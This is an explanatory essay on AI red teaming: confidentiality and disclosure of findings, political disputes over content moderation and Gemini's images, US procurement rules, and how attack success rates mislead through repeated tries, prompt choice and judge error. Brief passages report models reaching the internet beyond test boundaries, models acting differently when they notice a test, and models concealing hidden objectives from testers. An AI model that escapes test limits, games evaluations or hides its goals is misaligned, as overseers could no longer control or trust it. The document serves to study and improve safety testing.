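The table concerns publication, and a reason to withhold something from the public may not justify withholding it from a regulator. Anthropic, for example, briefed governments on biological findings that it would not publish. Most of the hazard entries apply to weapons or cyberattacks, but in the painkiller case, a question about a common drug endangers no one. The developer could reasonably withhold the 400 questions if it planned to reuse them, and perhaps the details of its training, but it would have no comparable reason to conceal that the model still gave dangerous answers to questions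 with brand names.

### What computer security does differently

Computer security has long combined confidentiality with accountability. Before a red team attacks a company's network, the two sides agree in writing on which systems the testers may attack, when and by what means. Rules of engagement include whom to call if something breaks and how to handle private data. The testers have to stay within those limits and report what they find. The owner authorises access that might otherwise be a crime, and names someone to receive the report. The public may never see that report, but an investigator who obtains it can check what the owner asked for and learned.

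When a flaw affects a widely used product, coordinated disclosure gives the maker time to repair it, and the expected publication date presses the maker to act. A repair also makes openness easier. After engineers updated the outdated component in Microsoft's video application and isolated it from the network, Bullwinkel and colleagues could describe the flaw in print with little danger to the product.

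AI developers have adopted parts of this arrangement. OpenAI's contracts set confidentiality rules, and the company says payment never depends on the results. However, the contract excerpts it published mostly concern the testers' duties. According to Reuters, evaluators asked developers in a public letter in September 2026 for control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter.

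The publication date is harder to copy, because when a model's weakness has no complete fix, the developer can always say it is too early to publish. An outside reviewer could examine that claim at fixed intervals, but only with access to the findings. Because some attacks work on several companies' models, telling one developer may not be enough. Anthropic said in 2023 that it was piloting a process for reporting national security risks to other developers and interested parties.

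Bullwinkel and colleagues note that engineers can usually reproduce ordinary security flaws, explain them and judge how serious they are. But when a model gives a harmful answer, testers may not know how often the same prompt would produce it or why the model gave it, and people may disagree about whether it was harmful. An AI testing record therefore needs to include the number of attempts and the scoring rule so that readers can interpret the result.

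A test may go beyond its scope even when that scope is written down. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside partners' cyber evaluations, beyond the boundaries the testers had intended.

Confidentiality also has different consequences when the people at risk are outside the agreement. A company usually bears much of the damage from a break-in to its own network, so it has a strong reason to act on a confidential report about that network. The woman in the painkiller case bears the damage from the chatbot's answer, and she has no say in how long the developer keeps the pharmacists' findings private.

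## The argument that hidden value judgements invite political blame

Nobody would defend the chatbot's answer in the painkiller case, but people agree much less about what counts as hate speech, bias or misinformation. A red team that tests for these has to choose a definition, and the public rarely sees that choice. Gillespie and colleagues expect this to cause trouble. They write that social media companies once made similar judgements out of sight, and that the secrecy became "a political liability".

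If this argument is right, secrecy also harms the developers who want it, because blame follows political interest when the public can't see the evidence on what a developer tested and decided.

### From a strange answer to a scandal

Gillespie and colleagues give this conclusion in half a sentence and leave out most of the steps. The reasoning seems to be:

1. A model produces something that offends or baffles people, and they share it widely.
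2. They want to know why it happened, but the developer has published no rule that covers the case, no test result and no account of who decided the model was ready.
3. They look for a motive instead. Some think the developer wanted this output and others think it was careless, and many choose the explanation that suits their politics.
4. The developer denies the accusation, but only its internal records could support the denial. Opening them might reveal trade secrets or embarrassing discussions of something else, so it keeps them closed.

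Red teams have had to write their own lists of harms, sometimes while designers were still unsure what to test for. OpenAI described "starting with an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusting from there. Early social media moderators worked similarly, under a rule that Gillespie and colleagues quote as "Feel bad? Take it down". Many platforms relied at first on their own engineers and other employees, who often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities received. Platforms could therefore expect blame both for removing too little and for removing too much.

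Employees often can't explain these judgements even if they want to. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) write in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that non-disclosure agreements often hide the practice from view. Industry insiders hold this view as well as critics, since the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and the person who led red teaming at OpenAI co-wrote the paper.

Gillespie and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft Research, state that their essay does not rest on a particular empirical study. They assert that social media set a precedent but do not document it, and most of their comparison concerns the working conditions of moderators and testers. The political part of the comparison needs to be checked against what happened with social media.

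### What happened to the platforms

In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. It cited its published rule against distributing hacked material. Two years later Elon Musk bought Twitter and gave journalists access to its internal messages, which they publicised as the Twitter Files. The messages showed that some employees had doubted whether the rule applied. Matt Taibbi, who reported them, wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the decision. Yet critics of government contact with platforms still use the Files, which are among the sources for Senate testimony by Weingarten (2025).

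This episode fits the argument fairly well. The rule was public, but Twitter's reasons for applying it were not, and people spent two years guessing at them. When the evidence came out, a new owner with strong political views had chosen who would see it.

Republicans in the House of Representatives then investigated whether President Biden's officials had pushed companies to censor people. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) claims that by the end of 2021, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in ways "directly responsive" to White House criticism.

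The same accusation reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users had sued the government, and in 2023 a district judge found that officials had probably violated their right to free speech. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned his order by six votes to three, without deciding whether officials had broken the law. The majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they hadn't shown that pressure from officials probably caused the platforms to restrict their particular posts. Platforms had their own reasons to remove such material and had begun doing so before much of their contact with officials took place. A record of who made each decision, and why, would have made the causal link easier to prove or rule out.

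Outside researchers were blamed too. Stanford University's Internet Observatory studied false rumours about the 2020 election and alerted platforms to some of the posts it found. The New York Sun's *Congressional Report on Social Media Censorship Unravels the Government’s ‘Ministry of Truth’*, a sympathetic account of an earlier House report, repeats the charge that the government worked with Stanford to conceal content it considered harmful. The Observatory also faced lawsuits and subpoenas, and by mid-2024 it had lost its founding director and research manager. Stanford said the group was short of funding and denied giving in to outside pressure. Third-party testers of AI systems are in a similar position because they also tell companies which outputs they consider harmful.

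Content moderation became a political liability, but secrecy was only one cause. Platforms were making decisions about an election and a pandemic, and many of their critics wanted different decisions and would have objected even if the process had been completely open.

### Gemini's images of people

The closest AI case began in February 2024, when Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Within weeks people were sharing its pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female Pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. The generator also refused many requests for images of white people. Conservative commentators and others accused Google of bias against white people, and Google stopped the tool from generating images of people.

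Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, reasoning that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but did not mention what testing Google had done before launch.

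Four days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that the responses were "completely unacceptable". According to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), he promised "robust evals and red-teaming" along with changes to product guidelines and launch procedures.

More red teaming would help only if the testers knew what to look for. Image generators often learn from collections in which most people are white and most doctors are men, so they may produce a page of white male doctors. A tester worried about stereotypes would mark that page as a failure, while a tester worried about accuracy would mark a Black Founding Father as one. Both are testing for bias, but fixing the first problem can cause the second, which is roughly what happened according to Google.

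Google's explanation leaves open what its testers knew. Several histories are possible, and each would leave different evidence in a testing record:

| What may have happened before launch | What the testing record would contain | What critics could fairly blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried historical requests | A threat model and prompts that omit them | Poor planning |
| Testers reported the images, but the fix failed | The finding, the fix and a failed or missing retest | A rushed launch |
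| Testers saw the images and scored them as successes | A scoring rule that rewards variety in every case | The values behind the rule |
| Managers knew about the images and accepted them | A report and a dated decision to launch | A deliberate choice |

Raghavan wrote that Google did not want inaccurate historical images. If readers believe him, this rules out a deliberate choice, but it fits any of the other histories. The third history is the kind of hidden value judgement that worries Gillespie and colleagues, because the testers would have done their job properly and the fault would lie in a rule the public had never seen.

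The argument fits Gemini less well in another respect, because anyone could see the images and Google admitted within weeks that it had deliberately aimed for variety. People who objected to that aim did not need a testing record, and publishing one would not have won them over. Better tests might have prevented the dispute even if Google had kept every result private.

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, sent requests to 16 companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent), OpenAI and Anthropic, seeking evidence of government pressure on AI companies. Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes the requests as letters seeking all communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech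 companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* calls them subpoenas and adds that they covered efforts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". That month the committee subpoenaed Alphabet for its communications with or about the executive branch, according to Goba's *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent* (2025). By November Jordan was also demanding that OpenAI explain its dealings with foreign governments over their speech rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025).

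A testing record would satisfy only part of these requests. It could show that testers looked for racial stereotypes and that engineers then changed the model, but it would not normally show whether an official had asked them to. A developer who wanted to rebut that charge would also need to keep a record of its contacts with governments.

### The "woke AI" order

In July 2025 President Trump made the hostile explanation of Gemini's images part of federal policy. The first example in his order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which matches Gemini. Trump attributed the images to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy.

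Trump and Raghavan agreed that Google had tried to make the images more diverse, but they disagreed about whether anyone had knowingly preferred diversity to accuracy. That depends on what people at Google knew before launch, and neither cited a test result.

The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. A vendor that loses its contract for failing to correct a breach also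 pays for the model's removal.

The government responded to hidden value judgements partly by asking for disclosure, much as Gillespie and colleagues might have advised, but it asked for very little evidence from testing. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry out the order. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, help for users and a way for them to report bad answers. Large developers already publish most of this.

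Red teaming appears only in a second list, of things an agency may request if it wants more assurance. That list also includes the vendor's bias test results and methods. Vought, who directs the White House budget office, mentions tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for two poems, each praising a politician from a different party, and check whether the model refuses only one request. But the memo sets no passing score and doesn't specify who should choose the pairs.

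Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication *Lawfare*, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts. The disclosures also go to the agency buying the model, with no requirement to publish them, so the public may still have nothing to consult when a strange answer spreads.

Agencies have since taken different approaches. In September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that deals mainly with data, suppliers and changes to the model (Legal 500, *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). GSA dropped most of the language about unbiased AI but kept a right to test for ideological content the user did not request (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Will's later article, *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), reports that vendors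 must still supply their testing methods if the government asks.

The Defense Department went further. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported its instructions to buyers in October. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains that the instructions include model contract terms that give a vendor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to break the principles. Officials can adapt these terms to the risk and complexity of a purchase.

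A single surprising answer can therefore start a formal dispute. A vendor that kept good records of its testing could use the 15 days to show how often the model gives such answers and what its testers had concluded about them. Without those records, the vendor would have to investigate from scratch or ask the official to trust it. Even good records might not settle the dispute, because the official still has to decide what counts as neutral and may answer to a president with firm views on the subject.

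### The case that safety testing is hidden speech control

Some critics believe that a company that tests a model for hateful or misleading answers, and trains it to avoid them, is deciding what people may read. They object to this as well as to the lack of publicity.

The best point in this argument is that a developer's control over what a model says is harder to notice than moderation. When a platform deletes a post, its author usually finds out and can complain. Training a model to avoid an argument removes nobody's post, so nobody receives a notice or has a decision to appeal. A user may never learn that the model would have answered differently before that training. One developer's judgement can also reach millions of people through other companies' products.

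Most of the papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed dealt only with disputed harms such as hate speech, which gives this complaint some support. A tester who marks an answer on such a subject as a failure takes a side in a dispute about values, even if the result is recorded as a technical finding.

The critics also distrust the government's role. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of certain powerful models to share red-team results with federal officials. Those officials could learn how a company judged its model's answers and criticise those judgements in private, without the public knowing about either. A Senate Commerce Committee paper warns that officials who had tried to control social media were now "setting their sights" on AI. If the House committee is right about what happened in 2021, a company might change its policy after private criticism without being ordered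 to.

This is a serious argument for disclosing the judgements, but a weaker one against testing. Much red teaming, such as testing whether a model will leak a credit card number or help someone make a weapon, has nothing to do with opinion. An untested model also reproduces whatever slant its training data had, so it isn't neutral. Trump's own order depends on somebody checking models for bias. The claim about the government's role also needs evidence that a particular official caused a particular change, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not show.

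Critics who worry about officials influencing what a model may write also have reason to worry about the order, which makes government contracts depend on ideological neutrality. Trump limited the order to federal purchases and wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. That limit matters, but a developer who wants federal business may prefer to change its model for everyone rather than maintain two versions.

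### Platforms that published and took the blame anyway

The main objection to Gillespie and colleagues is that platforms became more open and were still blamed politically. In 2018 Facebook published the detailed guidelines its moderators used and began reporting how much content it removed under each of its main rules. In 2020 it set up an outside board that reviews disputed decisions and publishes its reasons. The board's long explanation of its ruling on Donald Trump's suspension did little to calm his supporters. Stanford's researchers and their partners also published a long report on their election work in 2021, well before Congress investigated them.

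One possible reply is that the platforms published the wrong things. A rule and a yearly total don't explain why a moderator removed a particular post, and readers couldn't tell from Twitter's rule on hacked material why it applied to the laptop story. AI developers could make the same mistake by publishing a list of forbidden topics and an attack success rate, since readers couldn't tell from these how the judge had scored a disputed answer.

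More detailed evidence doesn't always settle the argument either. House investigators questioned YouTube's employees and obtained internal documents from technology companies, but members of the two parties came to opposite conclusions even though both had access to the investigation. In September 2025 a lawyer for Alphabet wrote to Jordan that Biden officials had pressed the company over pandemic posts that broke none of its rules. The House Judiciary Committee announced the same day that YouTube would let creators return if it had removed them for political speech. Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, told YouTube's chief executive that testimony from the company's own employees contradicted the letter. The witnesses he quoted included a vice president of product management, whom investigators had asked about government pressure.

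That investigation is an imperfect test of openness because the evidence came out years after the events, through politicians who had already taken sides. A record that a developer dates and publishes before a dispute would be harder to present selectively. In the Gemini case, it could have shown whether testers had tried historical requests and how they scored the results. People would still disagree about whether image generators should correct for stereotypes, but they would have less reason to argue about what Google secretly intended.

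Gillespie and colleagues note that the changing political climate in the United States may discourage companies from publicising their red teaming. A developer who expects critics to call its safety tests "woke" could keep testing but stop mentioning it, and the public would know even less than it does now.

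## Whether results from different red teams can be compared

Suppose one developer reports that red teamers achieved 10 per cent of their harmful goals against its model, and a rival reports 30 per cent. The first model may be safer, but its lower figure could also arise because its testers had less time, picked requests that almost any model would refuse, or used a grader that missed many of the failures. A court or regulator deciding whether one model was unusually dangerous has to rule out these differences in testing before it can use the figures.

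In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set out when results from different red teams can be soundly compared. They work at Microsoft and take most of their examples from academic studies of jailbreaking, so the examples show how such results can mislead, but not how often the results in developers' system cards do.

### What the figure estimates

An attack success rate describes what happened in one exercise. If testers pursued 100 harmful goals and the judge counted 40 successes, the rate is 40 per cent. Anyone who then calls the model less safe than another is also making a claim about how both models would respond to attacks the testers never tried. That claim uses the rate to estimate a wider probability, which statisticians call the estimand.

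Chouldechova and colleagues define that probability through a more exact kind of threat model, with three parts:

- a success criterion, which states what kinds of response count as harmful;
- a distribution of goals, which states what harmful requests the test represents and how common each is;
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and what resources the attacker has.

Testers can't use the first two directly, so they use a finite list of prompts instead of the full distribution, and a judge instead of an expert who always applies the criterion correctly.

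A fair comparison has to meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately estimates its own estimand. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack coherence, however many patients it enrolled. If it counted deaths carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, it would lack validity. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal either fault, because it accounts only for chance.

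### One try against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study in which Huang and colleagues compared a new and an established method of attacking a version of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. The new method scored 0.89 and the established one 0.31, but those scores came from different numbers of responses. For each goal, the new method collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. The established method got a single response.

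Suppose a model gives a harmful response to some request 1 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one harmful response in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 per cent. The same model would therefore score 1 per cent if a red team measured the success rate per try, and about 98 per cent if it measured the chance of at least one success in 392 tries. The table gives the chance of at least one success for other values.

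| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Either measure can be the right one, depending on the user. The last column better represents someone with a program that sends requests all night, while a single-try figure better represents the woman in the painkiller case, who asked once. A reader who doesn't know how many tries a figure allows can't tell which kind of user it describes.

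Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated Huang's experiment with 49 responses to each prompt under every setting, including temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single try stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as the temperature increased.

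These results are compatible because the same average success rate can come from different spreads of successes across prompts. If one prompt in five always works and the others never do, the success rate is 20 per cent whether each prompt is tried once or 49 times. If every prompt works one time in five, the single-try rate is also 20 per cent, but nearly every prompt will work at least once in 49 tries. Higher temperatures moved the model towards the second pattern, with fewer prompts that never worked.

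Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 plain prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 attack methods. That study gave each method about 50 tries but gave the unaltered prompts only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unaltered prompts 50 times at a high temperature, they reached an attack success rate of 0.83 on the smaller Llama 2 chat model, one of the safest in the original study. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges to score the responses, so the comparison between 0.83 and 0.88 is only approximate, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. The result still suggests that much of the methods' apparent success came from repeated tries.

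Llama 2 is too old for these rates to describe current systems, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary. A developer could lower its published rate by allowing fewer tries, without changing the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often defined their rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the released code. Readers can rarely correct the problem later unless the testers logged individual attempts, which is a good reason to include them in testing records.

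### Prompts that don't break the rules

A high success rate also means little if the requests were harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies prohibit. They reported that one attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with the "political activities" prompts against two OpenAI models, even though OpenAI explicitly bans that use.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the policy that was probably in force at the time. By their reading, compliance would clearly have broken the policy for only one prompt, which Llama 3 refused. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something rather than telling it to do so. When one prompt asked whether Llama 3 could write policy proposals for a candidate, the model replied with a request for more information.

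These are judgements too, and another reader might classify some of the seven differently. That is a problem because a success rate can't be more precise than the rule for counting successes. If a developer's critics cited the 80 per cent figure as proof that it ignored its own policy, the developer could fairly answer them only if someone had published the prompts.

Comparisons between topics have a similar weakness. A model may appear worse at handling hate speech than crime because the testers wrote harder prompts about hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues know of no principled method in current use for matching the difficulty of prompts across topics. Failure rates based on real users' requests would be easier to compare, because they would at least measure how often each kind of failure happens in use.

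### A judge that errs differently on each system

Even with the same prompts and the same number of tries, the judge can distort the result. Its errors have two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as failures. If α is the true rate of failure, the attack success rate that testers should expect on average is

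E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The first term counts the failures that the judge catches, and the other counts its false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
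| Expected attack success rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B appears much less safe, although the systems are equally safe and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. Readers could not detect this if the developer reported only that its judge was "80 per cent accurate". If the developer reported both error rates for each system, readers could rearrange the formula to α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) and recover 0.50 for both. In practice the error rates are also estimates, so the correction would be less exact.

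Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the choice of judge changed which of two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked safer. With a judge that followed fixed rules, the attack success rate was 24 per cent for Haiku and 40 per cent for Sonnet. With a judge that used ChatGPT, it was 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

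In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red teaming papers from major conferences and journals to find out where judges get their idea of harm. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to whatever program did the judging.

One attack, run with the same 520 requests on Llama 2 and Llama 3, produced 1,040 responses. Eight judges from the published literature scored these same responses, and the success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. A human annotator found rates of 4.2 per cent for Llama 2 and 5.0 per cent for Llama 3, a difference that could be due to chance.

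Six of the eight judges also scored the two models within one percentage point of each other. The other two ranked them in opposite orders. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite scored Llama 2 at 4.4 per cent and Llama 3 at 1.9 per cent, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored them at 3.5 and 7.7 per cent. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, and the moderation tool flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench difference was no longer statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, so the evidence for a reversal is weaker than the raw figures suggest.

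Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. When a tester asked Llama 3 for fake news, it produced an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Some judges flagged the violence, while others treated the story as a parody that would fool nobody. Judges that look for a refusal check whether the model complied with the request, but a developer worried about injury would need to know whether the response could hurt someone. The success rate also depended on the score required. One judge rated responses from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6 per cent if a score of 3 or more counted and 1.3 per cent if only a 5 did.

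Wan and colleagues used a single annotator, two older models and requests in English, so their human labels are a reference point and not the truth. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10, and they disagreed on the other 112. When Wan and colleagues tried a much stronger attack, every judge rated it more successful than the weaker one, by between 58 and 91 percentage points. A large difference can therefore appear whichever judge is used. The small differences that companies might cite to claim that one model is slightly safer than another are much less reliable.

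### What a clean result proves

Developers would most like to report that testers found nothing. If a model fails with probability p on each try, the chance of no failures in n independent random tries is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n, so after n tries without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three").

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI testing. No failures in 520 prompts means a failure rate below about 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. That is useful if the harm is common and not too serious, but it is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe, since a model that fails once in 1,000 tries would still pass all 520 prompts 59 per cent of the time. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, testers would need nearly 3,000 prompts.

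Kaur uses this to answer critics who think safety tests are close to worthless. If a model fails either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of the time, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which makes it strong evidence for that rate. If the choice is between 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. The value of a clean result depends on how rare the harm is, and testers can calculate that value before they start. But Kaur assumes the failure rates in these examples, because developers have published few reliable ones.

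In the painkiller case, the retest result of 4 in 400 exactly matched the developer's limit. If the questions were a random sample of what patients ask, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.5 per cent, so the retest didn't show that the model met the limit. A cautious developer would have needed a lower figure or many more questions.

The questions were also not a random sample. All four dangerous answers followed questions with brand names. If only 20 of the 400 questions used brand names, the model gave dangerous answers to one in five of those, and if half of real patients use brand names, the rate in use would be about 10 per cent. The developer could have truthfully reported a rate of 1 per cent in the test when the rate among its customers was ten times as high.

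Red teamers rarely sample prompts at random, because their job is to look for failures. The success rate of a determined team's attacks will therefore usually overstate how often ordinary users meet a failure. A better attacker may also find failures that a weak team missed. Test writers tend to produce many variations on a few themes, so 520 prompts may contain much less information than 520 unrelated ones. If the prompts came in groups of 25 similar ones, with a modest correlation within each group, they would be equivalent to only about 150 unrelated prompts by a rough standard correction.

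Kaur also compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most of the users were not attackers, so the comparison is a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

Trials are even harder to count when the tester adapts. Kaur would count an expert who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, as having run one trial, not 100. If the six pharmacists had worked this way and found nothing, the developer would have six clean trials, which by the exact version of the rule can only rule out a success rate above about 40 per cent for such an expert. Readers can't work out the number of trials from statements about thousands of prompts or hundreds of hours.

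One adaptive trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a team would succeed 90 per cent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time against an acceptable one. A failed attack is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model as with the dangerous one. Kaur calculates that a fixed test for a model failure that happens once in 1,000 prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. A team that breaks every model it tests has a high attack success rate but would tell the developer little about which model is safer.

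These percentages are invented for illustration. To measure the real ones, a developer would have to test the team on a model known to be dangerous and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur writes that laboratories often build dangerous reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a team found nothing because the model is safe or because the search was poor.

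Published results can also leave out simpler facts. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 test prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. Kaur points out that users would care about this figure because responses are what they receive. In a preliminary review of nine such public documents, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact count of both failures and trials. Kaur proposes a reporting template to fix this.

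### Comparisons within one company

A developer comparing two of its own models can avoid some of these difficulties by using the same prompts, judge and number of tries for both. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built.

Anthropic includes both deliberate attempts to get harmful material and ordinary requests that carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company warns results can change with the order of the answer options in a multiple-choice test. A model may also respond well to a first message but badly by the fifth, so single-question tests can miss the danger. The company recommends checking AI judges against human experts,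 reporting statistical uncertainty and recording the set-up so that others can repeat the test.

It also recommends that developers measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. In the painkiller case, the developer gave the model more refusal training, and dangerous answers fell from 31 to 4. Those two counts don't show whether the model became better at pharmacology or stopped answering questions about medicines.

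Anthropic's advice closely matches what Chouldechova and colleagues ask for, but readers would need the details of a particular test to see whether Anthropic or anyone else had followed it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading any safety evaluation as scientists read an experiment, by asking what was measured and which claims the measurement supports.

Standard procedures alone won't make red teams' results comparable. The teams need to agree on what they are measuring, and may then have good reason to measure it in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the same test can't fairly compare two versions of a system if one of them was trained on the test. A company testing for toxic speech in Canada would need different prompts in English and French, but could compare the results if both sets followed one definition of toxicity.

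Some evidence suggests that an imperfect test can still rank models correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether its models respected warnings. Models that often reasoned about what they were expected to do in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, which surprised the company. But models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test ranked them roughly correctly even though it gave the wrong rates. This is encouraging for comparisons between one company's models on a shared test, but it is little evidence that results can be compared when two companies each write their own tests.

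### The audit gap

Some safety claims would be hard to establish even with perfect statistics. A regulator may want assurance that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals from testers. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that red teaming can't provide this. A model that hides its objective throughout the test gives the same responses as a model that has none, so more prompts would not help.

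They call the resulting problem the "audit gap", the difference between the access that a law's safety claims seem to require and the access that outside testers can get. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and chose seven as their main cases. In all seven, outside testers lacked some of the access that the claims would need.

Seth and Sankarapu think ordinary testing is enough for many purposes, such as establishing that a model has a dangerous capability or putting bounds on its bias. For hidden objectives, they would add evidence from inside the model, such as results from a simple program that looks for signs of deception in its internal activity. In one experiment they cite, such programs caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Outside testers seldom have the access to do this, and Seth and Sankarapu concede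 that these methods alone are not yet mature enough to cover what ordinary testing misses.

The point about hidden objectives is convincing, but the evidence about the law is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also had to judge what kind of evidence each one "implicitly" assumes. A law that requires a developer to test a model and document the results doesn't necessarily require proof that the model has no hidden objective. They acknowledge that a developer may comply fully through paperwork while the underlying claim remains hard to check.

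The gap also matters less for many everyday harms, because people can see that the chatbot's answer about the painkiller was dangerous without looking inside the chatbot.

### Testing that only looks for examples

Many red teamers would reply that they look for failures so that engineers can fix them, not to measure anything, and that one good example is enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming methods as effective at identifying vulnerabilities, and a team can do that without estimating how common they are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, observes that open-ended red teaming changes the set of tests as new attacks turn up. A tester who drops an unproductive line of questioning for a promising one is doing the job well, but the resulting tests are not a sound sample for estimating how common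 failures are.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept this reply. They call such work an "existence proof" that a system can fail in a certain way, and they criticize people who turn the results into rates and compare them. Kaur adds that testers can prove a model is capable of a failure by reproducing it, but no number of clean results can prove that it isn't.

A single example can be enough for an investigator. If one pharmacist had found one dangerous answer to a question that used a brand name, and had reported it to the head of safety, the developer would have known about the danger before release. The lawyer could then ask what the company did next without knowing whether the answer came up once in ten tries or once in a thousand.

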